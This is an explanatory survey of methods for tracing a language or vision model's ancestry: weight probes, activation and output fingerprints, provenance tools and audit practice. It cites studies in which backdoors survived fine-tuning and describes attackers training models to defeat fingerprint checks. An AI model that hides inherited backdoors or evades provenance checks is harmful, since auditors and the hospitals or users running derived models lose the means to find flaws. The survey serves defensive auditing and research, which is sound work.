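With a single weight of 2, an input of 1, g = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the real step lowers the weight to 1.95, which reduces its square by 0.1975. The imaginary step lowers the input to 0.9, which reduces its square by 0.19. The formula gives a reduction of 0.2 for both squares.

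In experiments, the predicted and actual changes in the Gram matrix had a correlation of 0.98. Cha and colleagues also removed the part of each training step that leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. Small fully connected networks trained this way matched or beat ordinarily trained ones on three image datasets and were slightly worse on CIFAR-100. Most of the benefit of training therefore seems to come from the part that changes the Gram matrix.

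An older hypothesis, the Neural Feature Ansatz, instead links the Gram matrix to features at the end of training. According to it, the Gram matrix of a trained network's first layer is proportional to a power of a matrix measuring how sensitive the output is to each pair of inputs. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2026) prove this for networks without nonlinear steps, under idealised training, in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*.

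These results make it reasonable to probe Gram displacements, but don't show them to be the best clue to a model's training data. The formula covers one step of plain gradient descent, while real fine-tuning takes many steps, often with an adaptive optimizer. X₀ is the same for the whole tree, so D already determines both Gram displacements, which can make information easier for a classifier to use but cannot add any.

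### Choosing what to subtract

The base model may not be the best reference to subtract, because if every derivative in a tree moved partly in the same direction, that shared movement remains after the subtraction. Shin and colleagues' refined version, R-DSProbe, learns the matrix to subtract. This matrix starts as the average of the tree's training models and changes along with the probes, with a limit on the size of each step.

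They compared five references using the same four views:

| Subtracted from the weights | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MVProbe) | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Random matrix as large as the base | 91.2% | 92.3% | 82.5% | 76.8% |
| Base (DSProbe) | 96.8% | 95.9% | 83.8% | 77.9% |
| Average of the derivatives | 95.4% | 95.5% | 84.8% | 77.8% |
| Learned reference (R-DSProbe) | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.2% | 79.1% |

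Subtracting the base accounts for about three quarters of R-DSProbe's average gain over MVProbe, but it gave no gain for DINO. When Shin and colleagues tested each view separately, subtracting DINO's base made both second-order views less accurate, and using the learned reference more than made up for the loss. DINO's derivatives had moved furthest from their base on average, so the base may reflect less well what they have in common.

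R-DSProbe doesn't need the base's weights, so it can be used when the base is unpublished. It does need the models to be grouped by tree. For the three vision transformer trees, clustering by distance grouped all 2,988 models correctly without labels. Grouping mistakes lower accuracy. When Shin and colleagues replaced 5% of a tree's training models with models from other trees, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, and replacing 10% lowered it by 3.6 to 5.3. The replacements affected both the reference and the classifier's training examples, so the test doesn't show which mattered more.

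### How many labels are wrong

Each checkpoint has 100 yes-or-no labels, so R-DSProbe's 97.3% accuracy on ResNet means that it gets about 3 labels wrong per checkpoint. It gets about 3 or 4 wrong for SupViT, 15 for MAE and 21 for DINO. If the errors were independent, R-DSProbe would get all 100 labels right for only about 6% of ResNet checkpoints.

Compared with MVProbe, R-DSProbe reduced the number of wrong labels from 8.9 to 2.7 for ResNet, a fall of 70%, and from 22.1 to 20.9 for DINO, a fall of about 5%.

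The gain matters for rare classes. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 checkpoints were fine-tuned on foxes, and at ProbeX's 88.5% accuracy, only 14% of the flagged checkpoints were fox checkpoints. R-DSProbe, with 96.5% accuracy for the same tree, would flag about 19 of the 20 and 34 others, so 36% of its flags would be correct. At DINO's 79.1%, 7% would be correct.

The same method often scores differently in the two papers, so methods should be compared only within one table. ProbeX with 512 probes scored 73.3% on DINO in Heo and colleagues' tests and 69.9% in Shin and colleagues'. Seven summary statistics per layer gave 55.2% and 65.8% on ResNet, respectively, while Horwitz and colleagues had reported 63.1%. The groups used different training settings and sometimes different layers. R-DSProbe's lead over MVProbe on DINO is only 1.2 points, less than the 3.4-point gap between the two ProbeX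 results.

### Expressive power or a better reference

Heo and colleagues attribute the success of second-order views to their expressive power, meaning that they can separate matrices that look identical under XU. If that is the main reason, views of still higher order might help more. Shin and colleagues prove that expressive power continues to grow at higher orders. For 768 × 768 matrices and 128 probes, some pairs of matrices first become distinguishable at the third order, others at the fourth, and so on up to order 1,281.

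Both groups tested third- and fourth-order views, such as XXᵀXU. A larger classifier might do better just because of its size, so Shin and colleagues built controls with the same number of extra branches but no higher-order views. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Tree | Third order added, against MVProbe (Heo and colleagues) | Third and fourth added, against MVProbe (Heo and colleagues) | Third order added, against control (Shin and colleagues) | Third and fourth added, against control (Shin and colleagues) |
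|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | +0.9 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| SupViT | 0.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| MAE | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| DINO | −1.3 | −1.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 |

Higher orders helped ResNet and hurt DINO in both papers. Heo and colleagues found a one-point gain for SupViT, but it disappeared in the comparison with a control of equal size. Greater expressive power alone therefore does not make a view useful.

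These controls do not settle whether expressive power explains the benefit of the second-order views, since the gains could stop after the second order. Heo and colleagues raised ResNet's accuracy by 1.0 point when they added the second-order pair to the first-order pair, but they had no control of equal size. Shin and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ResNet by adding extra branches without any higher-order views.

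Reducing the number of probes gives better evidence that the reference is important. On ResNet, R-DSProbe needed only 6 probes per view to match MVProbe with 128. Six probes cover at most 6 of the layer's 256 input directions, so the first view missed far more of them than it would with 128 probes, yet accuracy was no worse. On the other trees, R-DSProbe needed 24 probes per view for SupViT, 32 for MAE and 96 for DINO.

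Subtraction adds no expressive power of its own. Because a probe is linear,

(X − X₀)U = XU − X₀U

so subtracting the base is the same as adding a constant to the response. Shin and colleagues tested whether a classifier could learn a suitable constant for itself. When the constant started at zero, accuracy on ResNet was 91.1%, no better than MVProbe. When it started at the value that subtracts the average derivative, accuracy reached 96.7%, close to R-DSProbe's 97.3%. Both classifiers could represent the same answers, but training found the better ones only from the better starting point. A learned reference in weight space still did best in every tree, perhaps because one matrix keeps the constants for all four views consistent.

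Shin and colleagues found that replacing the enlarged ProbeX with MVProbe added 8.0 points for DINO but only 1.2 for ResNet. Replacing MVProbe with R-DSProbe then added 1.2 points for DINO and 6.2 for ResNet. Most of the improvement for DINO therefore came from MVProbe's views and processing, while the choice of reference better explains the improvement for ResNet.

### Sharing one encoder across trees

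ProbeX needs a separate expert for every Model Tree, partly because training on several trees at once lowered accuracy. Subtracting each tree's reference removes the most obvious difference between trees, so a single classifier might work for all of them.

Shin and colleagues tested this by giving each tree its own probes, reference and first processing step, and sharing the rest. The shared part includes the encoder, which combines the probe responses into 512 numbers and holds about 96% of an expert's parameters. Sharing reduced the total for four trees from 139.5 million parameters to 38.7 million. Each further tree would add about 1.3 million parameters instead of 34.9 million.

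| Input | Separate experts, average accuracy | Shared encoder, average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 85.8% | 82.9% | 2.8 points |
| Base subtracted | 88.4% | 86.8% | 1.7 points |
| Learned reference subtracted | 89.1% | 87.6% | 1.4 points |

With a learned reference, the shared encoder was more accurate on average than separate experts that used raw weights, but the results differed greatly between trees. For MAE, sharing the encoder lowered accuracy by 6.9 points with raw weights and by 1.3 with the learned reference. For SupViT and DINO, sharing lowered accuracy slightly more with the learned reference than with raw weights. The subtraction may have solved a problem specific to MAE and, to a lesser extent, ResNet.

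All four trees were in the training data and used the same 100 classes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the encoder would work on a new tree, which would still need its own probes and some derivatives with known training data.

### Applying the method to ClinicChat

Using displacement probing on ClinicChat would require a collection of Alder derivatives with known fine-tuning data, including some trained on medical text. Shin and colleagues tested only image models. They consider language models the most promising next step because a method that needs less computation would help more with their larger families and matrices.

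If ClinicChat's uploader had shuffled the hidden units, the investigator would have to restore their order before subtracting Alder.

Because ClinicChat was fine-tuned from Birch rather than directly from Alder, subtracting Alder from ClinicChat leaves the combined effect of Birch's chat training and the later training on discharge letters. Subtracting Birch would isolate the effect of the letters, but only if the investigator has identified Birch as the parent and has its weights. The models in Model Jungle were all fine-tuned directly from their bases, so neither paper shows how well a probe can recognise the last of several rounds of training.

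## How reading weights differs from reading activations and outputs

The probes in ProbeX, MVProbe and R-DSProbe read a model's stored weights, without using any data or running the model. In interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, a probe is usually a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers a model's layers produce while processing an input. Such a classifier might use one layer's activations to predict whether a sentence is in the past tense, which requires running the model on that sentence first.

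In the ProbeX example, the layer's weight matrix has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The weight probe (1, −1) gives (1, −3) whatever the layer's input. The layer's activations are (2, 4) for the input (1, 1) and (0, 3) for the input (0, 1). An interpretability probe reads only these activations. Confusingly, papers on fingerprints also call their test inputs "probes".

Interpretability probes can also test ancestry. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* describes EasyDetector, which trains a classifier on one model's activations and checks how well it works on the suspect model's. Most activation methods instead compare the two models' activations directly, as the robust independence test does when it matches hidden units.

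### REEF and the bias in CKA

REEF, a fingerprint from 2025, compares two models' representations of the same texts. The investigator runs both models on 200 questions and records the activations at the last token of each question, producing a 200-row table for each model. REEF compares the tables using CKA, the score that AWM applies to weight matrices. CKA works even when the models have different widths. REEF treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated.

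REEF scores stay high even after long further training. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (October 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with six fine-tuned derivatives, including CodeLlama and Llemma, and REEF scored all six at 0.995 or above. The paper argues that REEF also gives high scores to unrelated models, partly because of a bias in CKA.

Plain CKA gives unrelated random data a score of 0.976 when the data has 200 rows and 8,192 columns. The inflated score comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, which hold each row's inner product with itself. AWM corrects for this bias. REEF is exposed to it because it uses only 200 questions, while a language model's representations have thousands of columns.

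The remedy is a debiased CKA that ignores the diagonals. If K̃ and G̃ are the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and **1** is a column of n ones, the corrected measure of agreement is

H(K, G) = [tr(K̃G̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀG̃**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·**1**ᵀK̃G̃**1** / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The last two terms inside the square brackets do the centring. Debiased CKA is H(K, G) / √(H(K, K) H(G, G)), and it lowers the score for the random data to 0.001.

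Unrelated language models still looked similar after debiasing. Seven pretrained models, none derived from another, had debiased similarity scores between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. When the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46. Architecture and shared inputs therefore explain part of the similarity, and training adds more. The researchers suggest that models trained on similar data learn similar representations.

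They then tested REEF on the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same seven models. Debiasing lowered the average score for unrelated pairs from 0.718 to 0.646 and for related pairs from 0.843 to 0.801, but the two groups still overlapped. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version.

### AttnDiff

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, compare changes in attention instead of the representations themselves. For each sentence, an attention head produces a table of how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The method has four steps:

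1. Write 60 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, which reverses the meaning, such as "increases" and "decreases" in a sentence about prices.
2. Run the model on both sentences and, for every head, subtract one attention table from the other.
3. Keep the three largest singular values of each difference. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each pair of sentences gives 3,072 numbers.
4. Compare the two models' 60-row tables by CKA.

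The subtraction removes attention patterns that depend on a sentence's topic and grammar, because fine-tuning can change these patterns considerably. It raised Llemma's score against Llama-2-7B from 0.29 to 0.986 and lowered the average for eight unrelated models from 0.37 to 0.16. The method needs 120 runs per model, which take about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card.

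In a test on 36 derivatives of Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models, AttnDiff had an AUROC of 0.988, almost the same as REEF's 0.987. The results for unrelated models are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues list scores below 0.23 for the unrelated models in their comparison with and without subtraction. But with a cut-off of 0.25, their method found all 36 derivatives with a precision of 81.8%, so it also accepted eight of the 33 unrelated models.

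*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* found much higher scores, averaging 0.751 for pairs of unrelated models. At a cut-off of 0.5, AttnDiff correctly rejected only 28.6% of these pairs. The researchers made their own 60 sentence pairs and used seven model families as references, so the method may depend on the choice of sentences or models. A higher cut-off would have separated related from unrelated models better, because related pairs averaged 0.988.

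### Trajectory fingerprints

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* offers its own fingerprint, TrFP, which measures how a representation changes from layer to layer. Let h₀ be the list of numbers for the last token before the first layer, and hₗ the list after l layers. For each of 200 texts, TrFP computes three numbers per layer:

- the relative size of the change, ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖
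- the difference from the previous layer's value, δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁, which is set at 0 for the first layer
- the total distance from the start, eₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖

Suppose a representation starts at (3, 4), moves to (6, 8) and then to (6, 0). The first change has length 5 and starts from a vector of length 5, so ρ₀ = 1 and e₀ = 5. The second has length 8 and starts from a vector of length 10, so ρ₁ = 0.8 and δ₁ = −0.2. The distance from the starting point, e₁, is still 5 because the second change partly cancelled the first.

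TrFP subtracts each layer's average over the 200 texts and puts the three numbers on a common scale. It then compares two models by cosine similarity, averaged over texts and layers. If the models have different depths, it compares layers at the same relative depth. Reordering the residual positions doesn't affect the score because the method uses only lengths.

The main test covered 56 models in seven families, with the base and instruction-tuned versions of each family as references. At a cut-off of 0.5, TrFP accepted all 98 related pairs and rejected all 672 unrelated ones. Its scores averaged 0.887 for related pairs and 0.248 for unrelated pairs. HuRef, which compares products of weight matrices, also rejected every unrelated pair but missed 6.1% of the related ones. REEF rejected none of the unrelated pairs, but the fixed cut-off exaggerates its failure because nearly all of its scores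 are above 0.5. The 672 unrelated pairs come from only 21 combinations of families.

In the TrFP results, Llemma scored 0.9995 against Llama-2-7B after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training, but three quantized models averaged only 0.88 against their originals. This is odd, because rounding the weights should change a model's computation less than long training does. The quantized models came from other families, so the near-perfect scores may partly reflect something particular to Llama 2.

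### Delta Activations and the traces of fine-tuning data

REEF, AttnDiff and TrFP look for a common ancestor. In *Delta Activations*, Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) assume that the base model is known and try to identify what a model was fine-tuned on. They noticed that a narrowly fine-tuned model sometimes reveals its speciality even when the prompt contains no real question. Given an instruction template that said only "Please provide a response", a model trained on code began writing a function to test for prime numbers, and one trained on medical text wrote about patients and medications.

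These replies appeared only occasionally, so Xu and colleagues measured activations instead. They ran the base and fine-tuned models on five such empty prompts, recorded each model's final-layer activations at the last token, and subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. The average of the five differences is the fine-tuned model's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B.

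For the main test, they fine-tuned 15 LoRA models from each of three bases, with three models for each of five subjects: law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and coding. Models on the same subject had no training examples in common. Xu and colleagues measured how well the embeddings formed groups by subject, using the silhouette score

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a model's average distance to others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A model with a = 1 and b = 2.5 scores 0.6. Delta Activations averaged 0.614, embeddings of the models' written replies 0.087, and the flattened adapter weights −0.043.

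The last figure is weak evidence against reading the weights. An adapter's effect depends on the product BA, and many pairs of B and A have the same product. For instance, doubling B and halving A changes every number in the file without changing the model. Xu and colleagues flattened the two matrices separately. ProbeX multiplies them first, and it identified the fine-tuning category of Stable Diffusion adapters well.

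Delta Activations was more sensitive to the learning rate than to the amount of training data. Varying the learning rate among the three models in each group lowered the score to 0.38, while varying the number of training examples left it at 0.62. The embeddings were also roughly additive. The embedding of a model trained on both mathematics and common sense was more similar to the sum of the two single-subject embeddings (0.65) than to either one alone (0.58 and 0.48).

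To test whether ClinicChat was trained on discharge letters, an investigator could fine-tune Birch on a few such letters and compare the resulting shift from Birch with ClinicChat's. Xu and colleagues tried this kind of search with 20 examples per subject, and the nearest group was correct in 13 of 15 cases. This method takes far less preparation than a weight probe, which needs hundreds of labelled derivatives. But it shows only which of the tested subjects fits best, and the investigator must already know the base model.

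### Testing outputs alone

If ClinicChat were available only through an online service, the investigator would have neither weights nor activations. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, NeurIPS, 2025) presents a test for this situation. The investigator sends unfinished sentences of five to twenty words to the suspect and a candidate parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token. The sentences have no obvious next token, since almost any model would predict it.

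Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the test needs a baseline. The investigator measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models that are definitely not its ancestors. The candidate passes only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

Suppose the suspect agrees with Alder on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 560. The difference in agreement rates is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.022, so z = 2.73 and the p-value is 0.003. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005 and the largest at most 0.05, so Alder passes. With the same rates on only 200 prompts, the p-value for the closest control would be 0.11, and the result would be inconclusive.

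Nikolić and colleagues tested this on two collections from Hugging Face, one with 10 base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and the other with 57 smaller ones. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95% and recall 80 to 90%. The derivative agreed most with its true parent in 93% of cases in the first collection and 89% in the second.

Raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 in the collection of smaller models increased recall from 56% to 77%, but more false matches lowered precision from 95% to 92%. The 5% significance level limits only errors caused by the choice of prompts. If two models are similar for a reason other than derivation, more prompts make that similarity easier to detect. The medium and large versions of GPT-2, for example, agreed on 64% of prompts, compared with an average of 33% for pairs of base models in that collection.

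Precision also depends on the control models. With only four, chosen at random, it was 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which includes specialised models. Five hundred prompts selected for disagreement between the candidate and control models worked about as well as 3,000 ordinary ones.

*Witness Overlap* applied the same test to its 176 language models to check that they could be grouped into families. The test identified 146 of the 160 true base-derivative pairs (91%) and falsely matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing a checkpoint with 200 unrelated bases would produce 0.08 false matches on average, compared with nine for He and colleagues' spectral fingerprint. This estimate is rough because the 2,400 pairs involve only 16 bases.

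Other output methods depend on the wording of replies or on unusual prompts. LLMMap compares the style and meaning of written replies. Llemma's LLMMap score fell from 0.89 to between 0.72 and 0.74 when Zhang and colleagues had another model paraphrase its replies. ProFlingo searches for strange prefixes that make the original model give a chosen answer, then counts how often the suspect model gives the same answer. One derivative that had been through preference training scored 0.04.

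### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

| | Weights | Activations | Outputs (next-token test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weight files | Weight files and the means to run them | Prompts and replies |
| Data | None for most fingerprints | 5 to 200 short texts | 500 to 3,000 prompts, plus control models |
| Cost | Under 30 seconds per pair (AWM) | About 5 minutes per 7B model (AttnDiff) | One token per prompt from the suspect, each candidate and each control |
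| Different width or depth | Defeats entry-by-entry comparison; GhostSpec and Trace can cope | Little obstacle | Little obstacle |
| Heavy pruning (Sheared-Llama-1.3B) | Raw cosine 0.02, HuRef 0.29, GhostSpec 0.89 | TrFP 0.89, AttnDiff 0.99 | No result for this model |
| Long further training (Llemma) | Raw cosine 0.51, HuRef 0.02; independence test below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | TrFP and REEF above 0.99, AttnDiff 0.98 | No result for this model |
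| Student distilled from random weights | Near 0 in small models | No direct test | May resemble its teacher |

The rows on pruning and further training give the strongest reason to use activations. Pruning Llama-2-7B to 1.3 billion parameters leaves few weights in their original positions, so both raw cosine similarity and HuRef fail to match the pruned model to the original. The smaller model still processes text in a similar way, so its activations remain recognisable.

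*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports a REEF score of 0.57 for the pruned model, using layer 18 alone, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.97, averaging over all layers. The choice of layer is a likely reason for the difference, because the same layer number can correspond to a different stage of processing in a shallower network.

Both papers compare their methods mainly with raw cosine similarity and HuRef, which are not the strongest weight tests. GhostSpec identified the same pruned model, and both AWM and the independence tests still worked after lengthy further training. The weights therefore still held evidence of ancestry that HuRef did not detect.

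In other tests, the connection to the original model was visible in the weights but not clearly in the activations. After Zhang and colleagues removed 5% of Qwen2.5-7B at random, its raw weight cosine to the original was 0.987 and its AttnDiff score was 0.996, but its REEF score was only 0.24. A derivative of Llama 2 trained by reinforcement learning had a REEF score of only 0.62, although its weight cosine rounded to 1.0000. Weights that similar should produce very similar activations, so a measurement fault may explain the low score.

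Activation methods have an advantage against disguise, because the investigator can keep the test inputs secret. In the TrFP paper, an attacker who knew the method trained two models to lower their scores. The scores fell almost to −1 on the attacker's own texts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave an attacker 12 of their 60 sentence pairs, the AttnDiff score fell from 0.992 to 0.738 on those pairs but was still 0.991 on a fresh set. Both attacks were short, and a more determined attacker might succeed. With most weight fingerprints, by contrast, an uploader can compute the exact score that the investigator will see and keep editing the weights until the score is low enough.

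Distillation is the least tested case. Thakur and Khoury's distilled students had weight scores near zero, which is correct if the scores are meant to measure ancestry. The AttnDiff tests of "distilled" models measure something different. For example, Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with Qwen2.5-14B, the model that supplied its weights, rather than with its teacher. Its high score of 0.988 is what any fine-tuned derivative should get.

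FuseLLM-7B is closer to a real test, because its developers combined Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA-7B and MPT-7B through their output distributions. The cosine similarity of its weights is 0.9997 with Llama 2, 0.02 with OpenLLaMA and 0 with MPT, so it appears to have inherited weights only from Llama 2. AttnDiff scored it at 0.996 with Llama 2, 0.795 with OpenLLaMA and 0.785 with MPT, which would mean that the method can mistake a model that supplied only training outputs for one that supplied weights.

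But these scores conflict with the same paper's score of 0.219 for Llama 2 and MPT. CKA is a cosine, so each score corresponds to an angle. FuseLLM would be 5° from Llama 2 and 38° from MPT. If all three scores come from the same inputs, Llama 2 and MPT can be at most 43° apart, but a score of 0.219 puts them 77° apart. Until somebody repeats the measurement, a high activation score could mean either inherited weights or imitation.

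## Attributing derivatives in open model repositories

An audit of ClinicChat would start with what the uploader has declared, combine several kinds of test, and end with a statement of how strong the evidence is. Accusing someone requires much stronger evidence than starting an inquiry.

### Why the parent matters

A model's licence terms can also apply to its derivatives. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Qwen2.5-14B and many other open models, allows people to modify and sell a work, but they must "give any other recipients of the Work or Derivative Works a copy" of the licence and mark the files they changed. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence also requires anyone who distributes a model made with Llama to "include 'Llama' at the beginning of any such AI model name". The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, so a distilled student can fall under the licence without inheriting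 any weights. If Alder had the same terms, the name "ClinicChat" would breach them.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification. Fine-tuning on discharge letters would take far less than a third. Applying this rule requires knowing which model was the original.

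Knowing a model's parent also helps when someone discovers a flaw in a base model. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) survived later fine-tuning. A hospital running ClinicChat would need to know about a backdoor in Alder, but a list of models sorted by publisher would not show that ClinicChat derives from Alder. Ancestry only identifies which models to check, since fine-tuning may have removed the flaw.

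### From the model card to a list of candidates

The audit starts with what the uploader declared. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name the parent in the "base_model" metadata field and describe the relation as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantization. A configuration file lists the architecture, including the number of layers and their width. Cisco points out that repositories often do not verify uploaders' claims, so a model described as "trained from scratch" may be a modified copy. A missing parent field means little, because most models lack one. An entry can also be correct but incomplete, for example if ClinicChat's card named Alder but not Birch.

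The next step is to screen the checkpoint against known bases. Cisco released a free tool for this in 2026, the Model Provenance Kit, which runs without a graphics card. Its compare mode scores how similar two models are. Its scan mode looks for a model's closest matches in a database of about 150 base models, which range from 135 million to over 70 billion parameters.

Stage 1 of the kit compares the models' configurations without loading any weights. Unrelated models can share an architecture, so a match at this stage doesn't reliably show that two models are related. Cisco says that two models with identical architecture specifications "can be confidently classified as related", but its own definition of provenance, published separately, excludes shared architecture as evidence. An auditor should use this stage only to choose candidates and always compare their weights afterward.

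Stage 2 calculates five signals from the weights. The last column of the table gives a general weakness of each kind of measure.

| Signal | What it compares | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | Geometric relations between token embeddings | A new vocabulary can disrupt them |
| Embedding norm distribution | Lengths of the embeddings, which reflect word frequency | Similar training text may give similar lengths |
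| Norm layer fingerprint | Values in the normalization layers | Unrelated models can look alike unless the averages are removed |
| Layer energy profile | How the size of the weights varies with depth | Similar training recipes may give similar profiles |
| Weight-value cosine | Weights in the same positions | Reordering the hidden units defeats it |

The kit combines the signals into a weighted average and counts two models as related if the result is above 0.70. It also compares tokenizers but leaves them out of the score, because unrelated models such as StableLM and Pythia use the same one.

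If a signal can't be computed, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, the kit averages the others, which can change the verdict. Suppose two unrelated models with similar recipes score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 on the first four signals and 0.02 on weight-value cosine. Their equally weighted average is 0.68, just below the cut-off. Without the last signal, which is the best evidence that the models are unrelated, the average is 0.85, above it. An audit should therefore list the separate signals along with the total.

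Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it misclassified four. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers of half the width, or replacing the whole vocabulary. These appear to be related pairs, which would mean that the kit found 51 of the 55 and made no false matches. Some may count as errors only because of how "related" was defined, since not every distilled student is a derivative.

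The benchmark produced no false matches in 56 pairs, but that sample is too small to rule out a true false-match rate as high as about 5%. At that rate, comparing one unrelated checkpoint with 150 bases would produce seven or eight false matches.

### Confirming a match and reporting it

If the scan ranks Alder first, the auditor can run an independence test on the two sets of weights, using the robust version in case the uploader has shuffled the hidden units. The overlap rule, with the coding model as a third checkpoint, can then show whether ClinicChat descends from Birch or Birch from ClinicChat. The auditor should also compare ClinicChat with other known derivatives of Alder, because Birch may be only the closest published relative.

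modelDNA, a tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, classifies a model as a copy, a quantized copy, a fine-tune, a heavier continuation, a merge, related only at the family level, or unrelated to anything in its database. It shows every score next to the range of scores for unrelated pairs. Its standard phrase is that the "weights are statistically consistent with derivation from" the named model, which describes the evidence without accusing anyone.

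Two auditors can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they define derivation differently. To prevent this, Cisco published a Model Provenance Constitution, which bases provenance on a causal chain between trained weights. Fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantization count as derivation, and so does distillation, even though a student can start from fresh weights. The constitution excludes models trained separately from the same random seed, although Zhang and Goldstein treat such models as related and an independence test would link them. It also excludes models of different sizes in one series and models that share only a tokenizer, a name or a training objective.

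As evidence of a link, the constitution accepts official documentation that names the parent and the method, direct verification of the checkpoints, or third-party analysis that is "peer-reviewed or widely cited". Similarity scores alone are not enough. The "widely cited" standard is weak, since people may cite an analysis because they dispute it.

Under the constitution, unclear cases default to "independent". Cisco argues that a false link can immediately lead to a licensing accusation, while later reviews can catch a missed link. This default makes sense for accusations, but when a security team is tracing a backdoor, a missed descendant may do more harm than an unnecessary check, so the team should accept weaker matches.

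### One false match in 2,400

Even an accurate test produces many false matches when an auditor applies it to a whole repository. *Witness Overlap* reports a trial in which the next-token test falsely matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing Alder with a million unrelated models would produce about 417 false matches.

Whether 417 is a lot depends on how many real derivatives there are. If n of the models descend from Alder and the test finds 91% of them, as it did in the same trial, the share of matches that are correct is

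0.91n / (0.91n + 417)

| Real derivatives of Alder | Derivatives found | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,100 | 417 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 910 | 417 | 69% |
| 20 | 18 | 417 | 4% |

The same result is therefore much better evidence for a popular base than for an obscure one. A prior reason to suspect ClinicChat, such as an unusual phrase it shares with Alder, makes it a better candidate than a random upload.

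The figure of 417 false matches per million is very uncertain, because one error in 2,400 trials is consistent with anything from about 11 to 2,300 per million. The small number of base models involved adds further uncertainty.

An auditor therefore needs a second test to confirm a match from a large search, and it should be one that can fail only for reasons that don't affect the first. Two models with similar training data might pass two different output tests, but an independence test on the weights, with a strict cut-off, should reject all 417 false matches if the weight files are available and the test's assumptions hold.

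### Publisher, country and lineage

Governments and companies often sort models by the publisher's country. In August 2026, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model's technical lineage is still detectable after another company trains it further and releases it under its own name. They work for Cisco and VAIL, which makes its own fingerprints, so both companies have an interest in showing that such tools are useful. Chang also co-wrote Cisco's posts about its kit.

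Chang and colleagues studied Nemotron, a family of models from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia states that it built some of these models on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own base models, so the researchers could check two fingerprints against known origins. Cisco's fingerprint uses the five weight signals. VAIL's runs each model on fixed inputs, fits a linear approximation to its outputs and records the sizes of the approximation's eigenvalues, which summarise how the approximation stretches its inputs.

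For each Nemotron model, researchers counted how many of the most similar models were Qwen models. They checked the 15 most similar in Cisco's catalogue of 184 models and the 100 most similar in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159.

| Documented base | Cisco: models | Cisco: average Qwen share (range) | VAIL: models | VAIL: average Qwen share (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% (7–33%) | 27 | 28.1% (0–54%) |
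| Nvidia's own | 9 | 11.9% (7–33%) | 10 | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% (0–0%) | 9 | 3.9% (0–18%) |

Qwen models make up 12.0% of Cisco's catalogue and 14.9% of VAIL's. Compared with what those shares would predict, they were 1.74 times as common near the Qwen-based Nemotron models in one catalogue and 1.89 times as common in the other. For all the Nemotron models together, the ratio was 1.46 with VAIL's fingerprint and 1.27 with Cisco's, though the 95% confidence interval for Cisco's ratio (0.99 to 1.56) just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, did not have more Qwen neighbours than expected.

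Both fingerprints put the three groups in the documented order. To check whether this could be chance, Chang and colleagues shuffled the group labels 100,000 times. The shuffled labels fitted the predicted order as well as the real ones did in none of the shuffles for Cisco (p = 0.00001) and in one for VAIL (p = 0.00002). These p-values overstate the evidence because the models are not independent. Sixteen of VAIL's 27 Qwen-based models come from three series, OpenMath, OpenReasoning and OpenCodeReasoning.

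The averages are also much clearer than the individual results. In Cisco's catalogue, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both for models built on Qwen and for models built on Nvidia's own bases, so an auditor could not tell from a model's share which group it belonged to. The neighbour count may understate the connection to Qwen, because the closest relatives of a Qwen-based Nemotron model may be other Nemotron models built on the same Qwen base.

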